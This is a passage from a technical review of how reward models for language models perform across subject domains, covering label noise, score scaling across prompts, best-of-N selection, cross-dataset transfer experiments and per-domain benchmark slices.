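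These results may not apply to most reward models, which don't train for long enough. Malik and colleagues describe a single pass through the data as common practice, although several recent projects use two or more. *Command A* (2025), a report on a language model for businesses, describes a "catastrophic collapse" in reward model performance on a second pass. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned the language model BERT, the effects of extreme weights took over 100 passes to settle, while BERT is usually fine-tuned for only three or four.

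Contradictory labels can also preserve the effect of weights, because no model can then fit every example. Noisy labels alone don't guarantee this. When Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the image labels, their network still memorised the training set and the weights' effect faded.

Weights probably do matter in a reward model trained for one pass, and the main limit is the data. Giving 200 legal pairs a weight of 7.5 adds no new legal questions and magnifies any labelling mistakes. The developer could instead discard pairs from common domains, which did change the predictions of Byrd and Lipton's networks. In the worked example, though, matching the target mix exactly would leave only 1,200 of the 10,000 pairs, because the 300 medical pairs would have to make up 25% of those kept.

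### Four explanations for a low score

Law's low accuracy in the example might come from scarce feedback, harder judgments, noisier labels or a lack of background knowledge in the underlying language model. A simple error model helps to separate them:

error = floor + a × n^(−b).

Here n is the number of training pairs in the domain, and the floor is the error that would remain with unlimited pairs of the same kind. The constant a sets the size of the error above the floor, and b sets how quickly that error shrinks as n grows. With b = 0.5, for example, quadrupling the number of pairs halves it.

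Each row below starts from the same 36% error on law with 200 pairs. The parameters are illustrative.

| Explanation | Assumption | 200 pairs | 800 pairs | 5,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce feedback | floor 10%, b = 0.5 | 36% | 23% | 15% |
| Harder judgments | floor 10%, b = 0.25 | 36% | 28% | 22% |
| Noisier labels | a fifth of labels wrong at random | 36% | 31% | 28% |
| Less background knowledge | floor 30%, b = 0.5 | 36% | 33% | 31% |

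Measuring accuracy at several training set sizes can narrow down the explanations. If scarcity is the whole problem, the reward model's error on law should fall to 15%, the same as on coding, once law has as many training pairs. Cutting coding to 200 pairs should likewise raise the error on coding to about the level seen on law.

If legal answers are harder to judge, more comparison pairs will improve the reward model's accuracy, but slowly. The relevant differences may be subtle or depend on facts that neither answer mentions, in which case the lowest error rate the model could reach with more data would also be higher. Capable lawyers with plenty of time should find such pairs difficult too.

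Noisy labels affect both training and testing. If a fifth of the test labels are wrong at random, even a perfect reward model scores only 80%. In the table's third row, correcting the test labels would cut the measured error at 200 pairs from 36% to about 27% without any change to the model. Noise also makes scarcity worse, because at this error rate a developer needs roughly 2.8 times as many pairs (1 ÷ 0.6²) for the same precision. Collecting several independent labels for each pair should help.

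Mistakes that lean in one direction are worse than random ones, because additional labels reinforce them. For example, on the LMArena mathematics pairs with one right and one wrong answer, only 74% of the votes went to the right answer, and more votes of the same kind could have taught a reward model to prefer the style voters favoured.

Researchers can test the effect of missing background knowledge by training different language models on the same pairs. *WorldPM* comes close to this test by training models of three sizes on up to 15 million forum pairs. On tests with definite answers, such as mathematics, code and science questions, more data didn't help the model with 1.5 billion parameters. The 7-billion model improved slightly on two tests and got worse on some harder ones, while the 72-billion model improved throughout. Larger models differ in more than knowledge, but the result shows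 that additional feedback can fail to help a model that isn't capable enough.

On tests of subjective preference, more data did not steadily improve results at any model size. Wang, Lin and colleagues suspect that the models and the tests applied conflicting standards, since their models became less swayed by length and formatting while some of the test judgments still favoured longer or more formatted answers.

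Older measurements suggest that scarcity alone is unlikely to produce a gap as large as the one in the example. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), doubling the training data added about 1.1 percentage points of accuracy, compared with about 1.8 for doubling the model's size. A formula fitted to helpfulness data in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) also gives a gain of about one point per doubling of data, assuming its logarithm is natural. Going from 200 pairs to 5,000 is about 4.6 doublings, which would add roughly 5 points, but the gap between law and coding is 21 points. The 5-point estimate is rough because the first few hundred pairs in a new subject may well add more accuracy than it assumes, and the helpfulness formula didn't hold for the paper's other preference data.

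### The case against scarcity

The strict version of the error model seems too pessimistic because it counts only pairs from the domain itself, which assumes that coding feedback contains no information about legal answers. Pretraining already exposes a language model to a great deal of legal text, and reward training may mostly determine which of the qualities it can already recognise should raise the score.

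The final layer of a scalar reward model makes this plausible. As Razin and colleagues set out, it takes the dot product of the language model's internal representation h (a long list of numbers) and a learned vector u. Suppose that training changes only u. After one step on a coding pair, the score gap between two legal answers changes in proportion to

(h_better law − h_worse law) · (h_chosen code − h_rejected code).

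If good legal answers differ from bad ones in roughly the same direction as good code differs from bad code, this product is positive, and training on the coding pair improves the model's judgment of legal answers. Relevance and completeness might be shared directions. The model could then learn to judge legal answers from thousands of coding and writing pairs as well as the 200 legal pairs.

There is some direct evidence for this. Wang, Lin and colleagues trained one model on 800,000 pairs from a mathematics forum and another on the same number from the wider StackExchange network. The two models' scores differed by at most 2.5 points on five general benchmarks. The same number of pairs from Reddit usually gave much worse results, so in this comparison the source of the votes mattered more than the breadth of subjects.

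General standards such as clarity, completeness and relevance are enough to pick the better answer in many general benchmark pairs. They help much less when an answer meets all three but gives the wrong filing deadline. Scarce feedback could therefore cause errors mainly in a small group of pairs where the better-looking answer is wrong, and these errors might barely lower the domain's average accuracy.

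### Comparing scores across prompts

Pairwise accuracy also can't show whether scores from different domains are on the same scale. Let c(x) be any number that depends only on the prompt x, and add it to every score for that prompt:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x).

Adding c(x) to the reward for every answer to prompt x doesn't change the gap between two answers A and B: [r(x, A) + c(x)] − [r(x, B) + c(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B). Every predicted probability and the training loss therefore stay the same, so the training data can't determine c(x). It might be 3 for every coding prompt and −2 for every legal one.

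Suppose a reward model scores two answers to a coding prompt 1.2 and 0.2, and two answers to a legal prompt 1.5 and −0.5. A threshold of 1 keeps the better answer to each prompt. Adding 3 to both coding scores makes them 4.2 and 3.2, so the same threshold keeps both coding answers. If the developer then raises the threshold to 2, both coding answers still pass, but the better legal answer fails.

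None of this changes how answers to one prompt are ranked, so it doesn't affect best-of-N. Nor does it affect some reinforcement learning methods, because they subtract the average score of a group of answers to the same prompt. It does matter when a developer filters a mixed dataset with a single score threshold, or takes a higher average score in coding as a sign that the chatbot is better at coding.

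Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, measured how poorly a threshold can transfer between datasets. They set thresholds that kept 30% of the answers in one half of the HelpSteer dataset. For five of the six reward models tested, the same thresholds kept 26–35% of the answers in the other half, but 46–60% of those in a second dataset, HelpSteer2.

Removing the differences between prompts isn't a good solution, though. For all six reward models, subtracting each prompt's average score on a separate set of reference answers reduced the helpfulness of the selected 30% of HelpSteer answers by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The training loss doesn't determine c(x), the part of the score that depends only on the prompt, but the models had evidently learned something useful about which prompts had better answers.

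Training on ratings as well as rankings can help set the scale. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that models selected better answers across prompts when they were also trained to match each prompt's average score to its average human rating. On HelpSteer, the version without this target had slightly higher pairwise accuracy (76.1% against 75.3% for the larger model) but selected a worse set of answers. Another option is to ask people to compare answers to different prompts, which the theory allows, according to *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024). The constants would then no longer cancel, but many people would struggle to say whether an answer about taxes is better than a short story.

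### How best-of-N selects errors

Ranking answers to one prompt avoids the problem of scale, but best-of-N still tends to select answers that the reward model overrates. If each score is the answer's true quality plus an error, the selection depends more on the errors as they get larger.

This calculation for the worked example assumes that true quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that the reward model's errors follow an independent bell curve whose width is set to match the accuracies in the table. With 16 candidates, a perfect reward model would select an answer 1.77 above average in true quality. At coding's 85% accuracy, the selected answer is 1.57 above average, and its score contains an error of about 0.41. At law's 64%, the selected answer is only 0.75 above average and the error is about 3.4, so most of its apparent quality is error. The size of the error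 depends on how the reward model scales its scores, but the gain in true quality doesn't.

In this calculation, more candidates always help a little. Real reward models can do worse, since their errors may be largest on unusual answers, which are more likely to appear in a larger set of candidates. Beyond some point, a higher score can mean lower quality.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how that point depends on the amount of feedback. A reward model with 70 billion parameters stood in for true human preferences. They trained much smaller models on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons, then used them to choose among up to 8,192 answers. Their theory predicts that the best achievable gain grows in proportion to

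√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K measures how strongly the selection favours high scores. For best-of-N, K is about ln N − (N − 1)/N, or 1.8 for 16 candidates and 8.0 for 8,192. The measured peak gains closely followed the predicted √log M. The pattern persisted, with a slightly looser fit, when random noise flipped about a third of the labels.

A domain with few comparisons therefore supports less selection before errors outweigh the gains, so a value of N that works for coding may be too high for law. Because the formula takes the square root of a logarithm, it also predicts a fairly small loss from scarcity. If each domain learned only from its own pairs, 5,000 comparisons would allow a gain about 27% larger than 200 would, whereas the gain for coding in the calculation above is about twice that for law. Applying the formula to separate domains is an extrapolation,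 and 200 is below the range that Aouad and colleagues tested, but the result again suggests that a twofold gap would need some cause besides the number of pairs.

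## Experiments that train on one domain and test on another

If good answers have much the same qualities in every subject, a reward model trained without legal feedback should still judge legal answers fairly well. Researchers can test this by training on one preference dataset and measuring pairwise accuracy on another. These experiments use no data from the target domain, which is a more severe shortage than a 2% share, so the accuracy lost is a rough upper limit on the loss that scarcity could cause.

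### How much accuracy reward models lose

Le and colleagues mainly tested whether a large model can learn from a smaller model's labels, using three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. For comparison, they also trained large models on each dataset's original labels. These are the results for a scalar reward model built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

| Trained on | HelpSteer3 test | Anthropic Helpful test | UltraFeedback test |
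|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

The model trained on HelpSteer3 scores 18.4 points lower when tested on Anthropic Helpful. A model trained on Anthropic Helpful gets only 72.6% on the same test, so 6.7 of those points reflect a test set that is harder or has noisier labels. The other 11.7 points come from training on a different dataset, though that figure may be a little high because Anthropic Helpful has 115,396 training pairs and HelpSteer3 has only 17,708.

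The harmlessness results are less regular.

| Trained on | Anthropic Harmless test | PKU-SafeRLHF test | RAIL test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Harmless | 72.5% | 92.6% | 90.2% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 64.9% | 89.3% | 81.2% |
| RAIL | 70.2% | 96.5% | 91.1% |

On PKU-SafeRLHF, the model trained on that dataset did worst. The model trained on RAIL beat it by 7 points, although the RAIL dataset is less than a third of the size. Models built on Qwen3 showed the same pattern. Noisy test labels can't be the reason, since a score of 96.5% is evidently possible. Training on many pairs from the target dataset therefore doesn't guarantee the best accuracy on it.

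Across both model families, training on a different dataset lowered scores by an average of about 8.4 points on helpfulness and 2.0 points on harmlessness. The safer of two answers may be easier to recognise by a common standard than the more helpful one.

An older study, *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, also contains a case where outside data was as good as local data. A 2-billion-parameter scalar model matched 74.4% of Chatbot Arena votes when trained on UltraFeedback and 74.1% when trained on Arena votes. UltraFeedback is about 15 times larger, which seems to have made up for the lack of Arena votes.

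The base model also affects accuracy on unfamiliar datasets. When the team replaced the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with the 7-billion version and kept the feedback the same, average accuracy on these datasets rose by 3 to 4 points for each of the three training sets. A weak score on an unfamiliar domain can therefore be partly due to the base model.

### What else changes with the dataset

Training a reward model on one of the three helpfulness datasets and testing it on another can lower its score by almost 12 points, even though none of the datasets is devoted to a single subject such as law. The datasets differ in length and in how the answers were judged, as well as in subject. HelpSteer3 prompts average 565 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and preferred answers 389, compared with 162 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. Several people graded each HelpSteer3 pair, Anthropic's annotators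 simply chose between two answers, and GPT-4 judged the answers in UltraFeedback.

Le and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these influences. A reward model may do badly on a new dataset because the topics are unfamiliar, but also because the answers are much shorter or the annotators have a different idea of helpfulness. This is the main limitation of most transfer experiments, and it affects any attempt to use their results to measure the effect of missing feedback on a subject. Even the cleaner test from Reddit summaries to news summaries, which used the same labellers throughout, changed the formality of the texts as well as their topic.

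Le and colleagues also tried to reduce the losses. They suspected that training on one dataset pulls a language model's internal representations towards that dataset's peculiarities and away from more general features. Their method, representation anchoring, keeps a frozen copy of the original language model and adds a penalty to the training loss:

total loss = preference loss + λ × (average squared distance between the two models' representations of the answer).

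With λ at 0.0001, the reward model can still adapt but is penalized for moving far from the original. In the Llama experiment where a large model learned HelpSteer3 preferences from a small model's labels, this anchoring raised the large model's accuracy on Anthropic Helpful from 54.4% to 61.2%. That is about the same as training on the original labels (61.0%) and far below training on Anthropic Helpful (72.6%).

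Across all the transfers, a student trained on the small model's labels was on average 6.4 points less accurate than a model trained on the target dataset with its original labels. Anchoring reduced the gap to 5.5 points. The gap was 5.2 points for models trained on a different dataset with its original labels, so anchoring removed most of the accuracy loss caused by poor labels but not the loss caused by changing datasets.

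The method failed when the HelpSteer3 experiment was repeated with Qwen3. Accuracy on Anthropic Helpful fell from 59.4% to 56.8%, below that of the small model that had supplied the labels. Anchoring more strongly or anchoring the middle layers lowered accuracy further, and even the original HelpSteer3 labels gave only 58.4%. Since neither better labels nor better-preserved representations fixed this, the most likely explanation is that the two datasets reward different things.

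The team also had reward models pick the best of four answers to UltraFeedback prompts. The anchored model trained on HelpSteer3 chose the top answer 48.9% of the time, compared with 55.5% for the one trained on UltraFeedback. Their pairwise accuracies were 72.1% and 77.4%, so the gap was slightly wider in best-of-four than in pairwise comparison.

### Between chat and mathematics

The experiments by Razin and colleagues involve a much clearer change of subject. They trained reward models on either 2,000 general chat pairs from UltraFeedback or 1,000 mathematics pairs from RewardMATH, using six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They tested every model on chat, two sets of mathematics pairs and one set of code pairs. The table shows average accuracy for scalar reward models and for the implicit reward models that DPO produces.

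| Trained on | Type | Chat | RewardMATH | RewardBench mathematics | RewardBench code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Scalar | 75.2% | 59.4% | 51.3% | 75.4% |
| Chat | DPO | 64.6% | 59.3% | 73.7% | 83.0% |
| Mathematics | Scalar | 48.7% | 97.1% | 98.8% | 60.4% |
| Mathematics | DPO | 47.5% | 97.2% | 51.5% | 74.0% |

The scalar models trained on chat did as well on code as on chat, but barely better than guessing on one of the mathematics tests. Razin and colleagues average the three unfamiliar tests to 62.1%, which hides this difference. How well feedback transfers evidently depends on the pair of domains, so results for code would poorly predict results for mathematics.

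Reward models trained only on feedback about mathematics were useless for judging chat responses. A model can learn to recognise a correct solution without learning anything about tone, relevance or completeness, which is evidence against the idea that all subjects share one notion of a good answer.

These results are also the strongest evidence here that missing feedback on a subject can greatly reduce a reward model's accuracy on it. Replacing 2,000 chat pairs with 1,000 mathematics pairs raised the scalar models' accuracy on RewardMATH by almost 38 points. This supports the suspicion that the first few hundred pairs on a subject improve accuracy much more than later ones. The scalar models also did extremely well on RewardBench's mathematics pairs, so the gain isn't simply a quirk of one dataset. However, both test sets could contain similar clues to the right answer, such as a characteristic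 way of writing out solutions.

But missing feedback can't fully explain the 51.3%. The DPO models started from the same language models, learned from the same chat pairs, and got 73.7% on the same test, so the 22-point difference came from how the model calculates its score.

The DPO models trained on mathematics scored 97.2% on RewardMATH but close to chance on RewardBench's mathematics. Razin and colleagues argue that DPO scores depend heavily on the exact words in an answer, whereas scalar models use a representation of the answer's meaning. In a small demonstration, they trained both types to prefer answers that agreed with a statement, then reworded the answers. The scalar models stayed at 100%, while the DPO models dropped to about 2%. DPO training had raised the scores of particular words and, as a side effect, lowered those of their synonyms.

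*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* had reported weaker results for DPO in 2024. On familiar data, DPO and scalar reward models performed about equally, with the scalar model ahead in 52% of comparisons. On unfamiliar datasets, the scalar model was ahead in over 90%, and DPO models lost on average 3 points more than scalar models, and at most 7 more. Those datasets consisted of conversations, summaries and answers to general questions, so changes of wording probably mattered more than they do in mathematics or code.

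Even that study found no consistent winner on reasoning. On RewardBench's reasoning pairs, the DPO model scored higher than the other type after training on Arena votes (73.6% against 62.0%) but lower after training on UltraFeedback (71.7% against 83.0%). It seems unsafe to call either type better for an unfamiliar subject without testing it there.

### From engineering questions to cooking questions

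A smaller change of domain might hurt performance less. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained chatbots on preferences from the Reddit forum AskEngineers and tested them on questions from AskCulinary. Another language model judged whether each answer was better than the one Reddit users had preferred. The experiment therefore measures the quality of the chatbots' answers, which is only indirect evidence about reward models.

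Win rates on engineering and cooking were usually within about eight points of each other, sometimes with cooking ahead. But the judge may have missed something, so these results may overstate how easily helpfulness transfers between neighbouring subjects. In one example, a cook asks why people put vegetables under a roasting turkey. The chatbot trained on engineering preferences explains it in terms of managing fat and preventing smoke and fire. The answer is logical and reads well, but it isn't how a cook would approach the question.

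Karouzos and colleagues repeated the test with a judge instructed to penalise this kind of mismatch. The engineering-trained chatbot's win rate on cooking questions fell from 61.5% to 57.6%, while the win rate of a chatbot trained on artificial cooking preferences rose from 75.5% to 79.0%. The drop of about four points is modest, but it shows that a general-purpose judge can miss an error that someone who knows the subject would notice. A benchmark with general-purpose labels could hide a reward model's weakness in the same way.

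Another of the team's experiments controls better for the effect of subject. The team wanted a chatbot that had learned from Reddit summaries to summarise news. A larger model wrote a new summary of each text, and the team treated it as preferred over the original. They did this separately for Reddit posts and news articles, using the same larger model for both.

DPO training on the original human preferences about Reddit summaries gave a win rate of 58.1% on news. Training on the artificial Reddit preferences raised it to 62.9%, and training on the artificial news preferences raised it to 78.5%. The larger model's better summaries account for the first gain of 4.8 points, and the change from Reddit to news accounts for the further 15.6.

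This result looks like strong support for collecting data in the target domain, but it provides little evidence about preference labels themselves. Chatbots that only imitated the larger model's summaries, without learning from any comparisons, went from 44.2% with Reddit data to 83.4% with news data, so most of the improvement must have come from the examples of good news summaries. The amount of data hardly mattered, since a tenth of the news examples gave 83.7%.

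About 10% of the summaries from chatbots trained on the artificial news data opened with the stock phrase "The article discusses", compared with about 0.2% of human-written summaries. The judge still preferred the chatbots' summaries, which is another problem with these win rates.

The summary experiment also shows why the size of a drop can mislead. With human preferences about Reddit summaries, DPO produced a chatbot that won 89.9% of comparisons on Reddit and 58.1% on news, a drop of almost 32 points. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, produced one that won 62.6% and 58.8%, a drop of under 4 points. GRPO's drop is smaller because its chatbot did much worse on Reddit, while the two chatbots are practically equal on news. Someone who needs news summaries can therefore ignore the drop and compare the news scores.

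### Learning from users' follow-up messages

These experiments mostly use curated datasets. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) instead trained reward models on what WildChat users wrote after reading an answer, then tested them on several subjects.

A language model first classified 10,000 follow-up messages. About 82% expressed no judgment of the answer, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. In a manual check, most of the neutral messages were new requests, although 14% were relevant follow-up questions that might indicate interest.

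The full process sorted follow-ups into five levels, from outright rejection to clear satisfaction. To find more positive examples, the team relabelled a neutral message as positive if it closely resembled one with positive feedback within two turns of the same conversation. This added about 12,310 examples. They then dropped the remaining neutral examples, which left about 186,000 at four levels.

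By these figures, positive examples make up nearly 30% of the final dataset, so its balance depends heavily on the sorting process. The instructions allowed the classifier, a language model, to give its own rating of the answer when the user's message was unclear, so some of the "user feedback" comes from the model rather than the user.

The reward model estimates the probability that an answer deserves more than level 1, more than level 2 and more than level 3. The answer's score is 1 plus the sum of these probabilities. An answer with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 scores 2.6.

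Peng and colleagues tested how much the number of users matters by building pairs of datasets of the same size, one with ten times as many users as the other. The dataset with more users consistently produced the better reward model, so more feedback from the same few people evidently doesn't fully replace feedback from others. But a larger group probably also asks about more subjects, so the benefit could come from varied people, varied topics or both.

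### What 572 labels changed

Users sometimes complain when a chatbot rightly refuses a dangerous request. The team found about 572 such complaints, only 0.3% of the dataset, and corrected their labels. They then trained models without this correction, without the added positive examples, or without either. The table shows the accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter version on RM-Bench, a test in which a reward model picks the better of two answers.

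| Slice | Full method | No refusal correction | No added positives | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 79.3% | 80.0% | 77.3% | 77.0% |
| Mathematics | 75.6% | 74.6% | 73.6% | 74.5% |
| Code | 65.8% | 64.8% | 65.5% | 64.8% |
| Safety, refusal is right | 90.4% | 28.5% | 68.3% | 39.7% |
| Safety, answering is right | 72.0% | 97.0% | 77.5% | 95.5% |

Without the correction, accuracy on requests that the chatbot should refuse fell by 62 points, to well below chance. Accuracy on harmless requests that it should answer rose by 25 points. The reward model had learned to penalize refusals, whether the request was safe or dangerous. Accuracy on chat, mathematics and code barely changed.

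Counting examples would not have revealed this problem, because both versions of the dataset could contain the same conversations under the same subject and differ only in the labels on some refusals. A developer would count the same number of safety examples for a model that was right 90% of the time and one that was wrong 70% of the time.

The result also suggests that a tiny share of the data can have more than a tiny effect. Refusals look very different from other answers, and users have little reason to praise them, so the model may have learned much of what it knew about refusing from these 572 examples. The other 99.7% of the data probably contained little to contradict them. A few hundred correct labels on filing deadlines might have less influence, because a wrong deadline looks almost exactly like a right one.

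A useful measure of coverage therefore counts the correctly labeled examples that show the distinction the reward model needs to make. The total number of examples in a subject is at best a rough substitute. Code has the lowest accuracy of the three ordinary subjects in the table, but we can't attribute this to scarcity without knowing how many of the 186,000 examples involved code and how many of those complaints were justified.

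### A calibration result that covers all subjects together

Peng and colleagues also tested whether their reward model's confidence matched its accuracy on RM-Bench. They converted the gap between two scores into a confidence level with the formula

confidence = sigmoid(a × score gap + b),

using half the test pairs to choose a and b and the other half to measure the error. The expected calibration error was 2.76%, compared with 8.81% for ArmoRM, an established reward model. Larger score gaps also went with higher accuracy. When the team kept only pairs with a gap above 0.2, about half of them remained, and the model was right on 87%.

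This is good calibration, but it is an average over all the subjects in the test. Suppose a model is 75% confident on both chat and code pairs, and is right on 85% of the chat pairs and 65% of the code pairs. With equal numbers of each, its overall accuracy is 75% and its measured calibration error is zero, even though it is overconfident by 10 points on code. Choosing a and b on pairs from the same benchmark also makes calibration easier than it would be for a developer with no labelled examples from a new subject.

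This model's scores were also more comparable across prompts. On 948 held-out WildChat answers, it scored satisfying answers above unsatisfying ones more reliably than several models trained on preference pairs did, even when the answers came from different conversations. Training on ratings probably helped, but the model may also have benefited from recognising topics on which users tend to be satisfied, the same shortcut that was possible with Meta's hearts.

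### The missing comparison

None of these five studies changes only the proportions of subjects in the preference data. Le and colleagues change the whole dataset, Razin and colleagues replace all the chat pairs with mathematics, and Peng and colleagues vary the number of users. The experiments show that feedback from one domain can be a poor substitute for feedback from another, but they don't measure how accuracy changes when a subject's share falls from 20% to 2%, as it does when user feedback is uneven.

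A direct test would keep the annotators, the models that write the answers and the base model the same throughout. Researchers could train on 10,000 pairs each time, vary the share of legal questions between 1%, 5% and 25%, and measure accuracy on every subject after each run.

They would also need a version that keeps the number of legal pairs fixed. Suppose one reward model learns from 200 legal pairs and 800 others, and a second learns from the same 200 legal pairs and 9,800 others, so the legal share drops from 20% to 2%. If the second model is worse at law, the extra feedback on other subjects is hurting its legal performance, and giving the legal pairs more weight might help. If it is better, the extra feedback is teaching it something useful about legal answers, and a small legal share is less of a concern than it looks.

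## General benchmarks broken down by domain

Testing finished reward models takes far fewer resources than training a new series of them on different amounts of legal feedback. Most of the evidence on how reward models perform across domains therefore comes from general benchmarks, with each domain scored separately. Comparing models that share a base model or a training set can make some explanations for a low score less likely.

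### How to build a sliced benchmark

RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues, has six slices. For four of them, the team took unreleased prompts from WildChat users, sorted them with a topic classifier and checked them by hand. These four slices contain 1,313 of the 1,865 prompts, or about 70%. The safety prompts come from CoCoNot, an earlier dataset about when a chatbot should decline a request, and the team wrote the prompts for the "ties" slice itself.

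Outside the ties slice, every prompt has one good answer and three bad ones. What makes an answer bad depends on the slice.

| Slice | Prompts | What is wrong with the bad answers |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | They contain factual errors, some of which a model inserted on request |
| Precise instructions | 160 | They break a rule, such as avoiding the letter u |
| Mathematics | 183 | They reach a wrong result |
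| Safety | 450 | They comply with a request that the chatbot should decline |
| Focus | 495 | They answer a slightly different question |
| Ties | 102 | They are wrong, while several other answers are equally right |

The labels also come from different sources. A program checked whether an answer followed the rule, two language models had to agree on factual accuracy, and the team verified every mathematics and safety example by hand. The answers come from 20 models, partly because reward models slightly favour text from the language model they started from.

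These choices largely determine how hard each slice is. An answer to the wrong question is usually easier to spot than a subtle factual error, so a reward model may score 95% on focus and 75% on factuality even if it has learned no more about focus than about factuality. Comparing several models on one slice is safer than comparing one model's scores across slices.

A reward model passes an item only if it scores the good answer above all three bad ones, so random guessing gives 25%. If scores are normally distributed, 37% accuracy on this test corresponds to about 62% pairwise accuracy. The ties subset uses a separate formula that also gives credit for scoring equally correct answers similarly.

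### How far luck can move a slice score

Small slices give imprecise scores. If a reward model gets a share p of n independent pairs right, the 95% margin of error is about

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

At 80% accuracy, the margin of error is about ±7 points with 124 pairs and about ±2.5 with 1,000. The margin for the difference between two slices of 124 pairs each is larger, about ±10 points, so scores of 84% on one subject and 77% on another could easily reflect the same underlying ability.

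Having many slices makes this worse. Suppose a benchmark has 20 slices of 124 pairs each, and a reward model's true accuracy is 80% on every slice. Its measured accuracy on the best and worst slices will still typically differ by about 13 points, and someone who looks only at those two would see a domain weakness that doesn't exist.

Many published domain subsets are about this small. According to *RM-R1* (2025), RM-Bench has 129 chat samples, 228 code samples, 441 safety samples and 529 mathematics samples. The reward model trained on WildChat follow-ups scored 79.3% on RM-Bench's chat samples and 65.8% on its code samples. With these sample sizes, the margin of error for the difference is roughly ±9 points, so the 13.5-point gap is probably real. This margin accounts only for chance in which items the benchmark contains, and wrong labels can add error in either direction.

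### Results on RewardBench 2

The table shows three of the models that Malik and colleagues tested. The two Skywork models are scalar reward models, both built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a general-purpose language model that the team prompted to act as a judge.

| Slice | Skywork, first version | Skywork V2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 69.9% | 84.6% | 75.5% |
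| Precise instructions | 42.5% | 66.3% | 61.9% |
| Mathematics | 62.8% | 77.6% | 89.8% |
| Safety | 93.3% | 96.7% | 88.1% |
| Focus | 96.2% | 98.4% | 80.5% |
| Ties | 74.1% | 81.2% | 81.1% |

The first Skywork model's scores range over almost 54 points. Much of that range reflects differences in difficulty between the slices, but comparing the two versions of the model still gives some evidence about causes. Skywork V2, which was trained on more preference data, gained about 24 points on precise instructions and 15 on both factuality and mathematics. An 8-billion-parameter base model can evidently judge much better than the first version did. The new data may also have been of higher quality, so the gain can't be attributed to quantity alone.

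Gemini scores 12 points higher than Skywork V2 on mathematics and 18 points lower on focus. A single overall average would put Skywork V2 first without showing that it is the worse choice for mathematics.

Malik and colleagues also trained 120 reward models on the Tulu mix (270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o), the Skywork mix (80,000 pairs selected from existing datasets), or both. Across five base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the best models trained on Tulu scored 69–75% on factuality, compared with 60–63% for those trained on Skywork. On focus, those trained on Skywork scored higher, at 83–94% compared with 71–76%, despite the smaller dataset. Combining the datasets gave the best average for every base model.

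Mathematics scores depended more on the base model. With both datasets combined, a reward model built on Qwen 2.5 7B scored 71.6%, while those built on Llama 3.1 8B and its Tulu descendants scored 58–63%. The Qwen-based model also scored slightly higher than two reward models with 70 billion parameters. Qwen models are good at mathematics, which fits the explanation that a reward model's background knowledge limits its judgment.

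A larger base model helped in some domains but not others. With the same training data, the 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 7 points higher than the 8-billion one on factuality and 8 points higher on mathematics, but slightly lower on precise instructions and focus. These figures are the best of several training runs, so differences of a few points mean little.

Scores on factuality and focus changed a lot with the choice of preference data, while scores on mathematics changed more with the base model, so the benchmark doesn't support a single explanation for all the low-scoring domains. Since nobody varied the number of examples of each skill, the results can't show how much of the effect of preference data is due to a scarcity of examples.

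Slice scores can help in choosing a reward model for best-of-N. In the best-of-16 experiments, factuality scores correlated most closely with the quality of the selected answers overall, and mathematics scores predicted results on mathematics and coding especially well. Focus and ties scores were less predictive, possibly because none of the seven test tasks directly required those skills.

Reward models with high benchmark scores did not always work well in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used each of 17 reward models to train the same chatbot, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before this training. One reward model with a benchmark score of about 50 raised that average to 60.2, and higher-scoring models from the same family did no better. Another, built on a different version of Llama, had the highest benchmark score of the 17, about 73, and was also the best at best-of-16,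 but it raised the chatbot's average only to 54.5. The team attributes this failure to a mismatch between the reward model's base model and the chatbot, which no part of the benchmark measures.

### Slices that test style

*RMGAP* covers the familiar domains of chat, writing, reasoning and safety, but its 1,097 items test whether a reward model can identify the style a user needs. For each item, language models wrote four answers to one question in contrasting styles, and then, for each answer, a request that it would suit best. For example, a terse, formal definition of armed robbery suits someone preparing legal documents, and a casual explanation suits a workshop for teenagers. Mathematics and code answers were checked for correctness, so even the reasoning items mainly test sensitivity to style.

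The table gives pairwise accuracy for four of the 24 model configurations tested.

| Model | Type | Chat | Writing | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 on Qwen3-8B | Scalar | 73.1% | 67.7% | 65.9% | 73.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, asked whether an answer is good | Generative | 71.3% | 62.8% | 63.0% | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four answers | Generative | 72.2% | 65.6% | 70.6% | 70.7% |
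| Qwen2.5-7B, scoring answers from 1 to 10 | Generative | 49.3% | 33.0% | 41.8% | 51.0% |

Writing was the weakest domain for 13 of the 14 generative configurations, whereas reasoning was the weakest for six of the eight scalar models. *RMGAP* suggests that long texts distract generative models, since the writing answers average 1,454 tokens, compared with 412 to 775 in the other domains. Scalar models may struggle with reasoning because mathematical derivations and code leave less room for differences in style, in which case their low reasoning scores have little to do with mathematical knowledge.

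The models in the first two rows share a base model. The one with preference training scores about 5 points higher on writing, 3 on reasoning and 2 on chat and safety. The two models also compute their scores differently, so this is only rough evidence that preference data helps most with writing.

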